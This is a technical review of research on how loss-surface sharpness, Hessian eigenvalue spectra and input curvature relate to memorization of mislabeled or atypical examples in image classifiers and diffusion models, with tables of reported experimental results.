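The experiments used two measures, the Fisher-Rao norm and Relative Flatness, that do not depend on how weight is distributed between layers. The Fisher-Rao norm is based on how fast the loss changes as all the weights grow in proportion. Relative Flatness, which despite its name is larger for sharper minima, multiplies second derivatives of the loss with respect to the last layer's weights by products of those weights.

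The first experiment raised the probability of a random label from 0.0 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1, with 100 small networks trained at each step. Networks with correct labels trained for 300 epochs (passes through the data), while those with random labels trained for 20,000 so that they could fit every point. Test accuracy generally fell as the labels became more random. The boundaries became irregular, and both measures were much higher than with correct labels.

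The control kept all the labels correct and moved the circles closer together, raising the ratio of the inner radius to the outer radius from 0.0 to 0.9. Every network classified every test point correctly, yet both measures rose as the gap narrowed. A sharp minimum therefore does not prove memorization. However, Relative Flatness was orders of magnitude higher with random labels than with close circles.

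All the networks in the control trained for 300 epochs, and closer circles are harder to fit, so networks trained on closer circles may have been sharper partly because they were less confident when training stopped. The Fisher-Rao norm is especially sensitive to confidence. In a ReLU network without bias terms, multiplying all the weights by the same factor only scales the outputs. The norm then depends only on the outputs and the labels, and it falls toward zero as a correct fit becomes confident.

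The same study repeated the random-label experiment with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, training five networks for each share of random labels. Every network reached 100% accuracy on the labels it was given.

| Share of random labels | Training loss | Fisher-Rao norm | Relative Flatness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.000100 | 0.031 | 33.7 |
| 20% | 0.000104 | 107.8 | 38.6 |
| 40% | 0.000107 | 160.7 | 42.1 |
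| 60% | 0.000109 | 203.8 | 45.0 |
| 80% | 0.000111 | 242.2 | 47.0 |
| 100% | 0.000109 | 283.2 | 47.1 |

The Fisher-Rao norm increases about 3,500-fold when a fifth of the labels are random, but most of this increase has little to do with the shape of a minimum. Mason-Williams and colleagues computed sharpness on the original labels for every network. A network that has fitted wrong labels misclassifies those images under the original labels, so it is far from a minimum of the original-label loss, and the slope is large. Between 20% and 100% random labels, the norm grows by a factor of 2.6. Five times as many wrong answers would by themselves multiply it by √5, or about 2.2.

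Relative Flatness avoids this problem because its second derivatives for the last layer do not depend on the recorded labels, so computing it with the random labels would have given the same value. It rises by 40% from the first row to the last, while the training loss differs by only 9%, so lower confidence can explain only a small part of the increase. This is fairly good evidence that random labels make the last layer sharper, but the effect is modest.

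A well-trained network can also look sharp because of the data used to measure its loss. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) argues that the solutions found by training on a large dataset are probably sharp minima of the loss on a smaller one. These solutions still generalize better than the flat minima found by training on the smaller dataset.

### Rescaling the weights

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) raised the best-known objection to this approach in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*. Their example is a network of rectifier units, which pass positive signals on unchanged and block negative ones. Multiplying one layer's weights by a positive number and dividing the next layer's weights by the same number changes the curvature of the loss but not the function the network computes.

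Even in a network with two weights, the sharpness of a minimum can change while the predictions stay the same. Let the prediction be w₂ × max(0, w₁x), and let the loss be half the squared error on one example with x = 1 and a target of 1. With w₁ = w₂ = 1, the fit is perfect and the trace of the Hessian is w₁² + w₂² = 2. With w₁ = 10 and w₂ = 0.1, the predictions are identical for every input, but the trace is 100.01. Since any minimum has equivalents that are arbitrarily sharp, sharpness measured this way cannot explain generalization.

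One way to answer this objection is to change the measure. In *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) multiply each second derivative by the sizes of the two weights it involves. In the example, each diagonal entry becomes w₁²w₂² = 1, so the trace is 2 for both versions. *Normalized Flat Minima* and the 2025 study of random labels use measures with similar corrections, and training on random labels still led to sharper minima.

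Another reply is that training does not end up at such artificial minima. *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021) calls them pathological counterexamples and cites Jiang and colleagues' comparison of more than 40 measures, in which sharpness was among the best predictors of generalization. Cheng and colleagues (2026) found, however, that curvature at the exact solution can fail to predict generalization even when the rise in loss over larger weight changes predicts it well. A network that fits its training data confidently would show this difference, because its loss is nearly flat close to the solution and steep further away.

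Whether training prefers flat minima is also uncertain. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (Xu, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) solves the case of a deep linear network exactly. In that case, stochastic gradient descent settles on the solutions whose gradients fluctuate least from batch to batch, among those that are equally good. These solutions are the flattest if the label noise is equally strong in every output, but they can be arbitrarily sharp if its strength varies greatly between outputs. However, this network cannot fit the noise, so the result does not directly apply to memorized labels.

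The rescaling objection also applies to individual directions. Rescaling a single hidden unit can change the order of directions within a layer from steep to flat, although rescaling the whole layer cannot, because it multiplies every curvature within the layer by the same factor. A ranking of directions by curvature therefore depends partly on a choice of scale that does not affect the network's behaviour.

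### Confidence and the late fall in curvature

Cross-entropy creates a different difficulty because it keeps falling as the outputs grow. Neyshabur and colleagues point out that the weights of a network with no training errors would therefore grow without limit, so their final size mostly reflects when training stopped. The final curvature also mostly reflects when training stopped, because curvature shrinks as the predicted probabilities saturate. At the training loss of 0.0001 in the table above, the model typically gives the recorded label a probability of about 0.9999, which makes the factor p(1 − p) about 2,500 times smaller than its maximum.

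Late in training this can reverse the trend in sharpness, as it did in the *Edge of Stability* experiments. Arpit and colleagues saw a similar reversal in the number of training images close to a decision boundary. It first rose and then fell, because minimizing the loss kept moving the boundary away from images the network already classified correctly.

According to *Distribution of Classification Margins* (2021), networks trained on true labels reach low loss by separating the classes well, while those trained on random labels have much smaller margins relative to the size of their weights, so they need larger weights to reach low loss.

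How much this matters depends on the measure. For example, a linear classifier with two classes and inputs of length 1 needs an output of 4.6 to reach p = 0.99. If true labels allow an output of 0.5 per unit of weight length, the weights must have length 9.2. If random labels allow only 0.05, they must have length 92. The trace of the Hessian, an absolute measure, is p(1 − p) = 0.0099 in both cases. Multiplying it by the squared length of the weights gives a relative measure, which is 0.84 for the true labels and 84 for the random ones. The score of Keskar and colleagues allows every weight to move by at least ε, however small the weight is, so for small weights it is close to an absolute measure. This may partly explain why it ranked some random-label networks as the flatter ones.

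Saturation could also account for the most surprising result of the 2025 study. Mason-Williams and colleagues found that regularized networks, which generalize better, are usually sharper. They take this as a sign that these networks learn more complex functions. Their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 include training with random rotations and crops of the images (augmentation) and with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), where the radius ρ sets how far the method looks for a higher loss. Adding the reported generalization gap to the test accuracy gives the training accuracy:

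| Training method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Fisher-Rao norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regularization | 100% | 72.0% | 0.032 |
| SAM, ρ = 0.05 | 100% | 79.4% | 0.107 |
| Augmentation | 99.0% | 88.6% | 3.94 |
| Augmentation and SAM | 97.7% | 90.8% | 5.57 |
| SAM, ρ = 0.25 | 93.3% | 83.5% | 8.71 |
| SAM, ρ = 0.5 | 64.5% | 62.9% | 14.8 |

The norm rises as the fit to the training set gets worse, and the sharpest network failed to learn a third of its training images. A less complete and less confident fit explains at least the large differences in the norm more simply than a more complex function does. Deciding between the two explanations would require comparing the networks at equal training loss.

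### Training for flatness

The evidence on generalization gives little support to the idea that training for flatness reduces memorization, as it should if memorization caused sharpness. Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, studied two-layer ReLU networks and found three situations. In the first, flatness provably guarantees generalization. In the second, some of the flattest solutions fail on new data, and so does sharpness-minimizing training. In the third, some of the flattest solutions also fail, but training avoids them for some other reason. A network can therefore fit its training set and be as flat as possible, yet still fail on new examples.

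In the table above, SAM with ρ = 0.05 raised test accuracy by more than seven points while the network still fitted every training image. The network may have memorized the same atypical images as before and learned the typical ones better. Test accuracy can't establish this, but estimating memorization scores under both training methods would test it directly. The hundred-memory model gives some reason to doubt that the scores would change much, at least when SAM is applied to the whole dataset at once, because private directions in that model add nothing to the top eigenvalue.

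### Why one number cannot locate memories

These experiments all compare whole networks, whereas Merullo and colleagues' finding is about directions within one network. The 40% rise in Relative Flatness, for example, could come from a few steep directions that became steeper or from many flat ones that became slightly less flat. Removing the flattest directions would erase the memorized labels only in the second case.

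Even a sharp minimum has many flat directions. Keskar and colleagues noted that the loss around their large-batch solutions rose steeply only within a small subspace (for instance, about 5% of the dimensions) and was relatively flat in most other directions. A search for the highest nearby loss measures only the steep directions.

A network trained only on random labels can't be used to find where memories are stored, because it has no correctly learned labels whose directions could be compared with those of the memorized ones. Such a network also learns more than the labels it memorizes. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) found that training on random labels first can help or hurt later learning on different images, so some of what the network learns must apply to images in general. A network with only a tenth of its labels wrong could be sharper than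 the same network trained on correct labels and still store the wrong labels in its flattest directions, because many small curvatures add up in the trace.

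## Shared and individual gradients in the curvature of image classifiers

Finding where a network stores memorized examples requires the spectrum of its loss curvature (the full list of eigenvalues) and a way to trace each part of the spectrum to the examples that produce it. Researchers had worked out much of this for image classifiers by 2020, though most of that work was not about memorization.

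### A few steep directions and many flat ones

The first measurements used networks small enough that every eigenvalue of the Hessian could be computed. In *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks* (2017), Sagun, Evci and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers of 30 units on artificial data with 2 to 50 clusters, one for each class. After training, nearly all the eigenvalues were close to zero. In the clearest cases, the number of large eigenvalues equalled the number of classes, although the count depended on the cutoff they chose. When they trained wider networks on the same 1,000 MNIST images, the large eigenvalues hardly changed.

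Counting dimensions explains much of the flatness. With softmax, only differences between outputs matter, so one image can add at most nine curved directions to the Gauss-Newton matrix of a ten-class network. A VGG11 network with 28 million weights, trained on 50,000 images, therefore has at most 450,000 curved directions, and at least 98% of its directions are exactly flat. A small move along those flat directions changes no training image's output, so if memories lie in flat directions, they should be in directions with small but nonzero eigenvalues.

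*An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density* (Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao, 2019) estimated the spectra of much larger networks. More than 99.99% of the eigenvalues were close to zero, leaving at most about 46 others in a ResNet-32 with 460,000 weights. Yet in a ResNet-32 trained without batch normalization, the eigenvalues near zero contributed almost half of the sum of all the eigenvalues' absolute values. Batch normalization, which rescales a layer's signals using the statistics of each batch, brought the largest eigenvalues much closer to the rest. The architecture, as well as the data, therefore affects how clearly the steep directions stand out.

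### Class means and differences within classes

*Measurements of Three-Level Hierarchical Structure in the Outliers in the Spectrum* (Papyan, 2019) traced the large eigenvalues to gradients that images of the same class share. *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra* (Papyan, 2020) extended this to the rest of the Gauss-Newton matrix.

Papyan takes the gradients that make up the Fisher matrix, one for each image and possible label, and groups them by the image's recorded class and the label in question, so that one group might contain all cat images treated as dogs. The matrix then splits into

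G = G_class + G_cross + G_within + a small remainder.

G_class comes from the mean gradient of each class over all the wrong labels. G_cross comes from the differences between a class's mean and the means of its groups, such as cats treated as dogs and cats treated as ships. G_within comes from the differences between single images and their group's mean. The small remainder comes from the mean gradients for the correct labels, which are close to zero after training.

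To see which eigenvalues each part causes, Papyan subtracted one part at a time. In a VGG11 trained on CIFAR-10 with 136 images per class, subtracting G_class removed the ten largest eigenvalues, and subtracting G_within removed the main mass of eigenvalues. The earlier paper had tested the role of the class means in three networks and three datasets, with 20 training-set sizes and 100 learning rates for each pair of network and dataset. In the best network of each setting, the class means closely predicted the largest eigenvalues.

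Class means could produce the directions of highest curvature even if most of each image's gradient is individual. Suppose there are ten classes of 5,000 images, and each image's gradient is the sum of a class part with squared length 1 and an individual part with squared length 25, with all class and individual parts at right angles to one another. A class direction then has an average curvature of 5,000/50,000 = 0.1, and an individual direction has 25/50,000 = 0.0005. Each individual direction has 200 times less curvature, although together the individual directions contribute 25 to the trace and the class directions contribute 1.

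This suggests that removing flat directions would erase what is specific to single images and keep what images in a class share. The distinctive part of a mislabeled image's gradient should be large, because the image is labeled as one class but looks like another. But Papyan's results do not establish this, and two of them complicate it.

- In the VGG11 with 136 images per class, the eigenvalues from G_cross were smaller than those from G_within. The flattest curved directions there were ones that many images shared, and an edit that started from the bottom would have removed them before the individual differences. With more training images, the two groups of eigenvalues merged.
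- If individual parts were private, the gap between G_class and G_within would grow in proportion to the number of images per class. Papyan found that it changed little. Images within a class may differ in ways that many of them share, such as pose or background. But each training-set size also had its own network, so the gradients and the confidence may have changed too.

A difference within a class also doesn't necessarily reflect memorization. Papyan used standard labels and did not test which images a network gets wrong after its flat directions are removed. Merullo and colleagues (2025) and Bernstein and colleagues (2026) made that kind of edit.

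The decomposition also covers only the Gauss-Newton matrix. Papyan found that most of the eigenvalue mass near zero in the full Hessian of a VGG11 trained on MNIST came from the remainder term, which involves the curvature of the network's outputs. The flat half of the total that Ghorbani and colleagues measured may therefore have little to do with individual images.

Other work supports the link between classes and large eigenvalues. *Emergent properties of the local geometry of neural loss landscapes* (2019) also attributes these eigenvalues to the clustering of output gradients, and *Unifying Low Dimensional Spectra in Deep Learning* (2024) derives the class and cross-class parts in a simplified linear model. *Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces of neural networks* (2023) reports that the large eigenvalues are smaller and fewer, or absent, at the start of training and in networks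 trained to predict at random. In a rough check on a ResNet-50 with ten classes, *Hessian Surgery* (2026) found eight clear outliers and a ninth value near zero, roughly in line with Papyan's count.

### Coherent gradients

In *Coherent Gradients*, Chatterjee made a similar argument about how networks learn. Suppose the gradients of two examples each have a common part and a private part, all of equal length and at right angles. Their sum contains the common part twice and each private part once, so a training step moves the weights twice as far in the direction that helps both examples as in either direction that helps only one. With 100 such examples, it would move them 100 times as far. A network should therefore learn common patterns first and fit exceptions later. As with curvature, averaging dilutes the private parts, which cancel only if they point in opposite directions.

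The argument does not fully apply to curvature, because opposing gradients cancel in the mean but both add to the Gauss-Newton matrix. A direction can therefore have high curvature even if the mean gradient along it is too small to drive much learning.

Chatterjee tested the idea on MNIST by shuffling the labels of 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the training images. A network with one hidden layer of 2,048 units eventually fitted every training label in all five cases. It learned the untouched labels faster than the shuffled ones, but it learned them more slowly when fewer labels were untouched. With 25% or 50% of the labels shuffled, images with untouched labels accounted for most of the fall in loss at first, and images with shuffled labels accounted for most of it later. Chatterjee estimated these contributions from only 400 images and 600 weights, and described a related difference in the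 first ten steps as "somewhat significant but not overwhelmingly so".

In a second experiment, Chatterjee clipped the most extreme of the 100 per-example gradients in a batch for each weight, so that no single image could move the weight far. When at least the two highest and two lowest values were clipped, training accuracy never exceeded the share of labels that were still correct. With 25% of the labels shuffled, this share was 77.5%, since about a tenth of the shuffled labels are right by chance. The network could thus learn the digits without memorizing the errors. This is good evidence that memorizing depends on gradients that few examples share, at least in a small network. But the clipping acted on single weights during training, so it does not show where a finished network stores memorized examples or how steep the loss is in the corresponding directions.

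Zielinski, Krishnan and Chatterjee extended the tests to ResNet-18 and ImageNet in 2020, using training methods that suppress weak gradient directions without computing a gradient for every example. *Generalization vs. Memorization in Autoregressive Deep Learning* (2025) reports that these methods greatly reduced the gap between training and test performance, even when many labels were wrong. But Chatterjee and Zielinski concluded that the connection between measured gradient alignment and generalization "is complicated", in a passage quoted in *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior* (2022).

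Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues (2021), in *On the Geometry of Generalization and Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, found further evidence that networks learn shared patterns first. They trained a VGG-16 on CIFAR-100 with half of the labels shuffled. Before the network fitted the shuffled labels, it predicted the true classes of many of those images. Memorization then changed mainly the later layers, and resetting the final few layers to their earlier weights restored generalization. The two stages overlap, however. *Understanding Memorization from the Perspective of Optimization via Efficient Influence Estimation* (2021) found that networks learn easy and difficult examples at the same time, but learn the difficult ones more slowly, and that examples with random labels behave like extremely difficult ones. Slow learning also tends to reduce flatness, because an example that the network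 fits late is less saturated when training stops.

### One way to learn and many ways to memorize

In *Neural Network Memorization Dissection*, Gu and Tresp (2019) compared what different networks learned from the same data. They trained two VGG11 networks from different random starting weights, a VGG13 and a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10, once with true labels and once with random ones. All of them reached 100% training accuracy. They then used an image generator to produce images that one VGG11 assigned as strongly as possible to a given class, and measured how far the other networks' predictions for those images differed.

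The networks agreed closely when trained on true labels, even across architectures, but disagreed strongly when trained on random labels. Even the two VGG11 networks, which differed only in their starting weights, disagreed strongly on random labels. Gu and Tresp summarize the contrast as "One way to Learn" and "N ways to Memorize". Agreement fell steadily as the share of random labels rose.

The many ways are differences between networks, not between examples in one network. The generated images were also not in the training set, and training on random labels does nothing to make networks agree on new images. The result is consistent with memories depending on accidental features, but two networks could disagree like this whether or not each memory has its own direction in weight space. Gu and Tresp did not measure weight curvature.

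### What pruned networks lose

Pruning, the removal of weights to make a network smaller, provides older evidence about what flat directions do. Optimal Brain Damage, which LeCun and colleagues published in 1990, estimates how much the mean training loss would rise if a weight were set to zero. The estimate is ½hw², where w is the weight and h is the curvature of the loss along it. The method removes the weights with the lowest estimates.

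A weight that matters only to one memorized example gets a very low score. Suppose a weight of 0.5 has a curvature of 25 for one example out of 1,000 and none for the others. The average curvature h is then 0.025 and the score is about 0.003, although deleting the weight would raise that example's loss by about 3.1. A weight of the same size with a curvature of 1 for every example scores 0.125 and is kept. The score also depends on the size of the weight, so a shared weight of 0.05 with a curvature of 1 scores only 0.00125 and would be deleted before the weight that holds the memory.

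Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, asked which images suffer from pruning. They used magnitude pruning, which removes the smallest weights and does not measure curvature at all. They removed the weights gradually during training, and trained 30 networks at each level of pruning. For each test image, they checked whether the most common prediction of the pruned networks differed from that of the unpruned ones. The results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, which has 50,000 test images in their setup, were as follows:

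| Change to the networks | Test accuracy | Images with a different usual prediction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | – |
| 30% of weights removed | 76.46% | 1,819 |
| 50% of weights removed | 75.87% | 2,193 |
| 70% of weights removed | 75.02% | 3,073 |
| 90% of weights removed | 72.60% | 5,136 |
| Weights stored in 16 bits, none removed | 76.65% | 2,019 |

The affected images were already hard for unpruned networks, which classified only 39.81% of them correctly. In a study with 85 people and 1,230 images, participants judged the label wrong or inadequate for 20% of the affected images and 9% of the others. The affected images also more often showed several objects, or an object easily confused with one from a similar class.

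The last row of the table is a reason for caution about the results for lighter pruning. Storing the weights with less precision removes no weights and barely affects accuracy, yet it changed the usual prediction for about as many images as removing 30% or 50% of the weights. Roughly 2,000 images may be so ambiguous that any small difference between groups of networks changes their usual prediction. The increase at 70% and 90% is harder to explain this way.

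Even that increase is only indirect evidence about memorization, because a network cannot have memorized test images, and one pruned during training may never have learned what it appears to have forgotten. A direct test would be to prune a fully trained network by curvature and compare its losses on mislabeled and correctly labeled training images.

### Newer tests of steep and flat directions

In *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks*, Kühn and Rosenow (2026) explain most flat directions without reference to particular examples. In a network without nonlinear units, one can change the weights of one layer and undo the effect in the next, so the output stays the same for every input and the loss is exactly flat in these directions. Rectifier units break most of these symmetries, but only weakly, which leaves a small curvature.

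They tested this on a three-layer network with 410,880 weights trained on CIFAR-10. After they rescaled the inputs so that 100 dimensions dominated, a linear version of the network, without rectifiers, predicted 100 × 9 = 900 steep directions. Apart from nine outliers, the 900 steepest directions in the real network had almost no overlap with the flat directions of the linear version. The real network's 5,000 steepest directions covered about 95% of the predicted steep directions, so its other 400,000 or so must lie almost entirely in the linear version's flat subspace.

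A direction can therefore be nearly flat because of the architecture rather than because few examples use it. Both explanations can be true at once, because how a rectifier breaks a symmetry depends on which units an image activates. The small curvature that remains could come from a few images or from all of them. Kühn and Rosenow did not separate this curvature by image, as a participation ratio would, or add wrong labels.

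Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, looked at the steepest direction instead. They trained a network to tell automobiles from trucks using 10,000 images, including 50 altered to be extreme and 50 typical ones with the wrong label. When they shifted the extreme images along one common direction, the gradient of that group lined up almost perfectly with the steepest direction of the Hessian. When they shifted each image equally far in its own random direction, the alignment fell sharply, and the group's influence along the steepest direction fell by a factor of about ten. The images had to be unusual in the same way for their gradient to align with the steepest direction, as the averaging argument predicts.

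In the same experiments, the gradients of unusual examples sometimes lined up with steep directions. Among the unaltered training images, those further from their class average lined up more with the steepest direction late in training (a rank correlation of 0.39), but not earlier. With cross-entropy loss, the 50 mislabeled images had the strongest influence along that direction, because their gradients remained large after the network had become confident about the other images. These measurements use gradients for the recorded labels, and those gradients shrink once the network fits the labels. A mislabeled image can therefore have a strong influence along the steepest direction while the network is learning its label, even if the network ends up storing that label in a flat direction.

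## Curvature around single training examples

The averaging argument assumes that the loss on a memorized example, taken alone, is sharply curved. The best-known evidence is Garg and colleagues' score, which measures how the loss on one image curves as its pixels change and the weights stay fixed.

### Estimating input curvature

A CIFAR image has 3,072 pixel values, so the Hessian of its loss with respect to the input, written Hₓ here, has about 9.4 million entries. For an ImageNet picture of the usual size it has about 23 billion. Garg and colleagues avoid computing this matrix:

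1. Draw a random vector v whose entries are all +1 or −1.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels at the image x and at x + hv, with h = 0.001.
3. Divide the difference between the two gradients by h, which gives approximately Hₓv, and square its length.
4. Repeat with ten random vectors and average the results.

The average estimates tr(Hₓ²), the sum of the squared eigenvalues of Hₓ. Squaring stops negative curvature from cancelling positive curvature. For example, eigenvalues of 3 and −3 give a trace of 0 but a score of 18. Squaring also gives much more weight to the most sharply curved directions, since one eigenvalue of 10 counts as much as a hundred eigenvalues of 1.

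The final score is the average over all epochs of training, because curvature saturates by the end of training. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, the average curvature around training images rose until the network began to overfit, around epoch 20, and then fell. The curvature around validation images, whose loss the network does not minimize, kept rising. Garg and colleagues used a two-dimensional example to trace the fall to the network's growing confidence. Once every training point was on the right side of the decision boundary, the outputs kept moving apart while the boundary hardly changed.

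Averaging curvature over epochs gives higher scores to images that the network learns late, because they stay unsaturated for longer. Suppose two images each have a curvature of 1 until the network learns them and 0.01 afterwards. Over 300 epochs, an image learned at epoch 20 averages 0.076 and one learned at epoch 150 averages 0.505, although the finished network has the same curvature around both. Learning speed cannot be the whole explanation for high averages, however, because the 5,000 CIFAR-100 images with the highest memorization scores had above-average curvature at every epoch.

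### Agreement with memorization scores

With weight decay (a penalty on large weights), the curvature scores had a cosine similarity of 0.82 with Feldman and Zhang's memorization scores on CIFAR-100 and 0.72 on ImageNet. The similarity was 0.90 for the most memorized tenth of CIFAR-100 and 0.87 for the 50,000 most memorized ImageNet images. Garg and colleagues computed the curvature scores from a single network, whereas Feldman and Zhang trained thousands.

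Cosine similarity makes the agreement look closer than it is. Neither list contains many negative numbers, so even unrelated scores would have a clearly positive similarity. For instance, two independent lists of exponentially distributed values have a cosine similarity of about 0.5. If one list is nearly constant, the similarity is about 0.71. The most memorized images all have high memorization scores, so the higher cosine similarity for these images does not show that curvature ranks them better.

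Finding wrong labels is a more direct test. Garg and colleagues changed between 1% and 10% of the labels at random and ranked the images by curvature. They report the probability that a random mislabeled image scores higher than a random correctly labeled one, which would be 50% by guessing. They compared curvature with two other measures, low confidence in the recorded label and Confident Learning, which flags labels using cross-validation.

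| Dataset | Wrong labels | Input curvature | Low confidence | Confident Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1% | 100.0% | 99.4% | 99.7% |
| MNIST | 10% | 99.9% | 96.1% | 98.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 97.4% | 84.2% | 92.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 92.9% | 81.5% | 93.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1% | 90.9% | 85.0% | 83.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10% | 84.3% | 83.4% | 84.6% |

Curvature does best when few labels are wrong. When 10% of the labels are wrong, it does no better than Confident Learning on either CIFAR dataset, and on CIFAR-100 it beats plain confidence by less than a percentage point.

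Some of the highest-scoring images may also be ones that the network cannot memorize. When networks were trained without weight decay, 36 of the 60 CIFAR-100 images with the highest curvature, and 45 of the top 100 in ImageNet, belonged to pairs of duplicates with different labels. Feldman and Zhang's scores missed these pairs. Garg and colleagues suggest that the networks used to compute those scores had not trained for long enough, and that duplicates make the scores unreliable.

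A simple calculation gives another reason. If the two pictures are identical, no network can give both recorded labels. A network trained on both copies will give each label about half the time. If one copy is left out of training, the network will almost never give that copy's label, so the copy's memorization score is about 0.5, too low to be among the highest. When both copies are included, the predicted probability of each label stays near 0.5, where p(1 − p) is largest, so the curvature does not fall toward zero.

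### A bound on memorization

Ravikumar and colleagues looked for a theoretical reason for the agreement. For a training set of m examples, they prove that with high probability

|mem(i)| ≤ (1/L) × (expected input curvature at example i, after training without i) + c,

where L is the largest possible loss and curvature means the trace of Hₓ. The constant is

c = [ρE‖α‖³/6 + mβ + (4m − 1)γ + 2(m − 1)Δ]/L.

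The symbols in c come from the assumptions:

- Stability: removing one training example changes the expected loss on new data by at most β.
- Generalization: the average training loss differs from the expected loss on new data by at most γ.
- Model bias: the expected loss is within Δ of the loss of the true relation between inputs and labels, whatever the training set.
- Smoothness: the Hessian changes by at most ρ per unit of distance between examples.
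- Neighbours: the dataset contains two examples separated by a small displacement α.

The theorem also requires a bounded loss, although a version for cross-entropy replaces L with 1. The proof compares the loss on an example with the loss on a nearby one. The slope term cancels when the displacement averages to zero, leaving the curvature and a remainder that depends on ρ.

The constant is too large for the bound to limit memorization in practice. With the 50,000 images of CIFAR-100, the generalization term alone is about 200,000 × γ/L. A memorization score cannot exceed 1, so the bound is informative only if γ is below about 0.0005% of the maximum loss L. The theorem suggests a linear relation between curvature and memorization but does not prove one.

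Ravikumar and colleagues tested the relation on 1,000 CIFAR-100 networks and 100 ImageNet networks that Feldman and Zhang had released, each trained on a random 70% of the data. They averaged each image's curvature over the networks at the end of training and sorted the images into 50 bins by memorization score. They plotted the highest curvature in each bin against the bin's average memorization score. The points lay close to a straight line, except towards the ends, particularly on ImageNet. A fit that also accounted for the number of images in each bin matched the points better.

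This plot does not test the bound. The theorem sets a minimum curvature for a given memorization score, so a test would need the lowest curvature in each bin. The highest value also tends to be larger in bins with more images. The experiments measured tr(Hₓ²) rather than the trace in the theorem. Doubling Hₓ doubles the trace but quadruples tr(Hₓ²), so a straight-line relationship for one generally means a curved one for the other.

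The averaging over networks raises a more important problem for the premise about memorized examples. For each image, about 30% of the networks trained without it, and these may dominate its average because they are not saturated on it. If an image has a curvature of 1 in the networks that trained on it and 100 in the others, its average is 30.7, and 98% of that comes from the networks that never saw it. That would fit the theorem, which concerns a network trained without the example, but the averaging argument requires the example to be sharp in the network that memorized it. Reporting the two groups of networks separately would show whether it is.

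### Images that raise the scores

Do, Chandrasekaran and Alabi (2025), in *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores*, altered training images to see whether a seller of data could make it look more valuable. Their experiments also test what input curvature measures, because they estimated memorization scores directly, from 100 networks per run. They kept the labels and either swapped in images from another dataset or treated each image as a matrix and replaced it with its pseudoinverse, a generalization of the matrix inverse. The pseudoinverse images look nothing like the originals. For a ResNet-18 with 100 altered images, the scores changed as follows:

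| Training images | Curvature, MNIST | Curvature, CIFAR-10 | Memorization, MNIST | Memorization, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| From another dataset | +0.13 | +0.14 | +0.02 | +0.02 |
| Pseudoinverse | +0.14 | +0.08 | +0.36 | +0.20 |

Both changes made the images sharper, but only the pseudoinverse images became much more memorized. On CIFAR-10, the images from another dataset had higher curvature than the pseudoinverse images but a lower memorization score.

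A likely reason is that the networks trained for only five epochs on MNIST and ten on CIFAR-10. Do and colleagues measured curvature after the second or fifth epoch. If a network still hasn't fitted an image when training stops, the image cannot have a high memorization score, even if its loss is sharply curved. Curvature early in training can therefore pick out images that are hard to fit, whether or not the network later memorizes them.

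Moving images to the decision boundary of an already trained network hardly changed their curvature. A newly trained network has its own boundary, so an image near one network's boundary may be easy for the next network to classify.

Memorization scores and curvature rose less when more images were altered. For a VGG-11 on CIFAR-10, the memorization score rose by 0.43 with ten pseudoinverse images, 0.23 with 100 and 0.09 with 1,000. Curvature rose by 0.41, 0.37 and 0.24, respectively. This would be expected if the altered images share features, since a network trained on more of them relies less on any single one.

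### Copying in diffusion models

Diffusion models generate images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. During training, a model reconstructs real images from noisy versions of them, and its loss is the squared error of the reconstruction. Sule and colleagues trained such models on 128 to 4,096 ImageNet pictures and on 128 or 10,240 photographs of faces from the CelebA dataset. At intervals they generated 10,000 images from each model. They counted an image as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest.

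Small training sets led to much more copying. With 128 ImageNet pictures, 99.8% of the generated images were copies after 150,000 training steps. The share peaked at 85.0% with 512 pictures, 19.9% with 1,024 and 0.57% with 2,048. With 4,096, the only copies were three at a single checkpoint. These figures come from the paper's appendix, but the main text reports that copying reached 100% for every training set except the largest. Models trained by flow matching, a related method, copied more, reaching 96.2% with 1,024 pictures.

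The average curvature of the training images rose along with copying, but it started to rise earlier, so a rise alone does not show that a model has begun to memorize. Comparing it with the average curvature of validation images was more useful. On CelebA, the two averages moved together until copying accelerated and then separated. With 10,240 faces, this happened after about 100,000 steps. On ImageNet, the validation curvature fell to a minimum and rose again once the models were copying heavily. The validation loss fell throughout, so it did not reveal the change.

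Sule and colleagues propose using the gap between the two averages, relative to the training curvature, to decide when to stop training. But on ImageNet this gap peaked when most of the models were already memorizing, and they acknowledge that detecting when memorization begins would require a better statistic.

The training curvature behaves differently here than in classifiers, where it eventually falls. This is probably because squared error does not saturate as cross-entropy does.

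At most checkpoints, images that the model had copied had higher average curvature than the rest, although the difference varied with the size of the training set. But once a CelebA model reproduced every training image, an image's curvature did not predict how often the model copied it.

A rough calculation suggests why. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the reconstruction with respect to the clean image, and let K = I − J. If the reconstruction is roughly linear near the image, the input Hessian of the squared error is 2KᵀK. At moderate noise levels, a model that has learned general features reproduces many small changes to the image, so J is close to the identity in those directions and the curvature is low. A model that has memorized the image returns the stored version despite such changes, so J is zero and the Hessian is 2I. Curvature therefore rises as the model memorizes an image,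 but it is the same for every fully memorized image, so it cannot predict which of them the model copies most.

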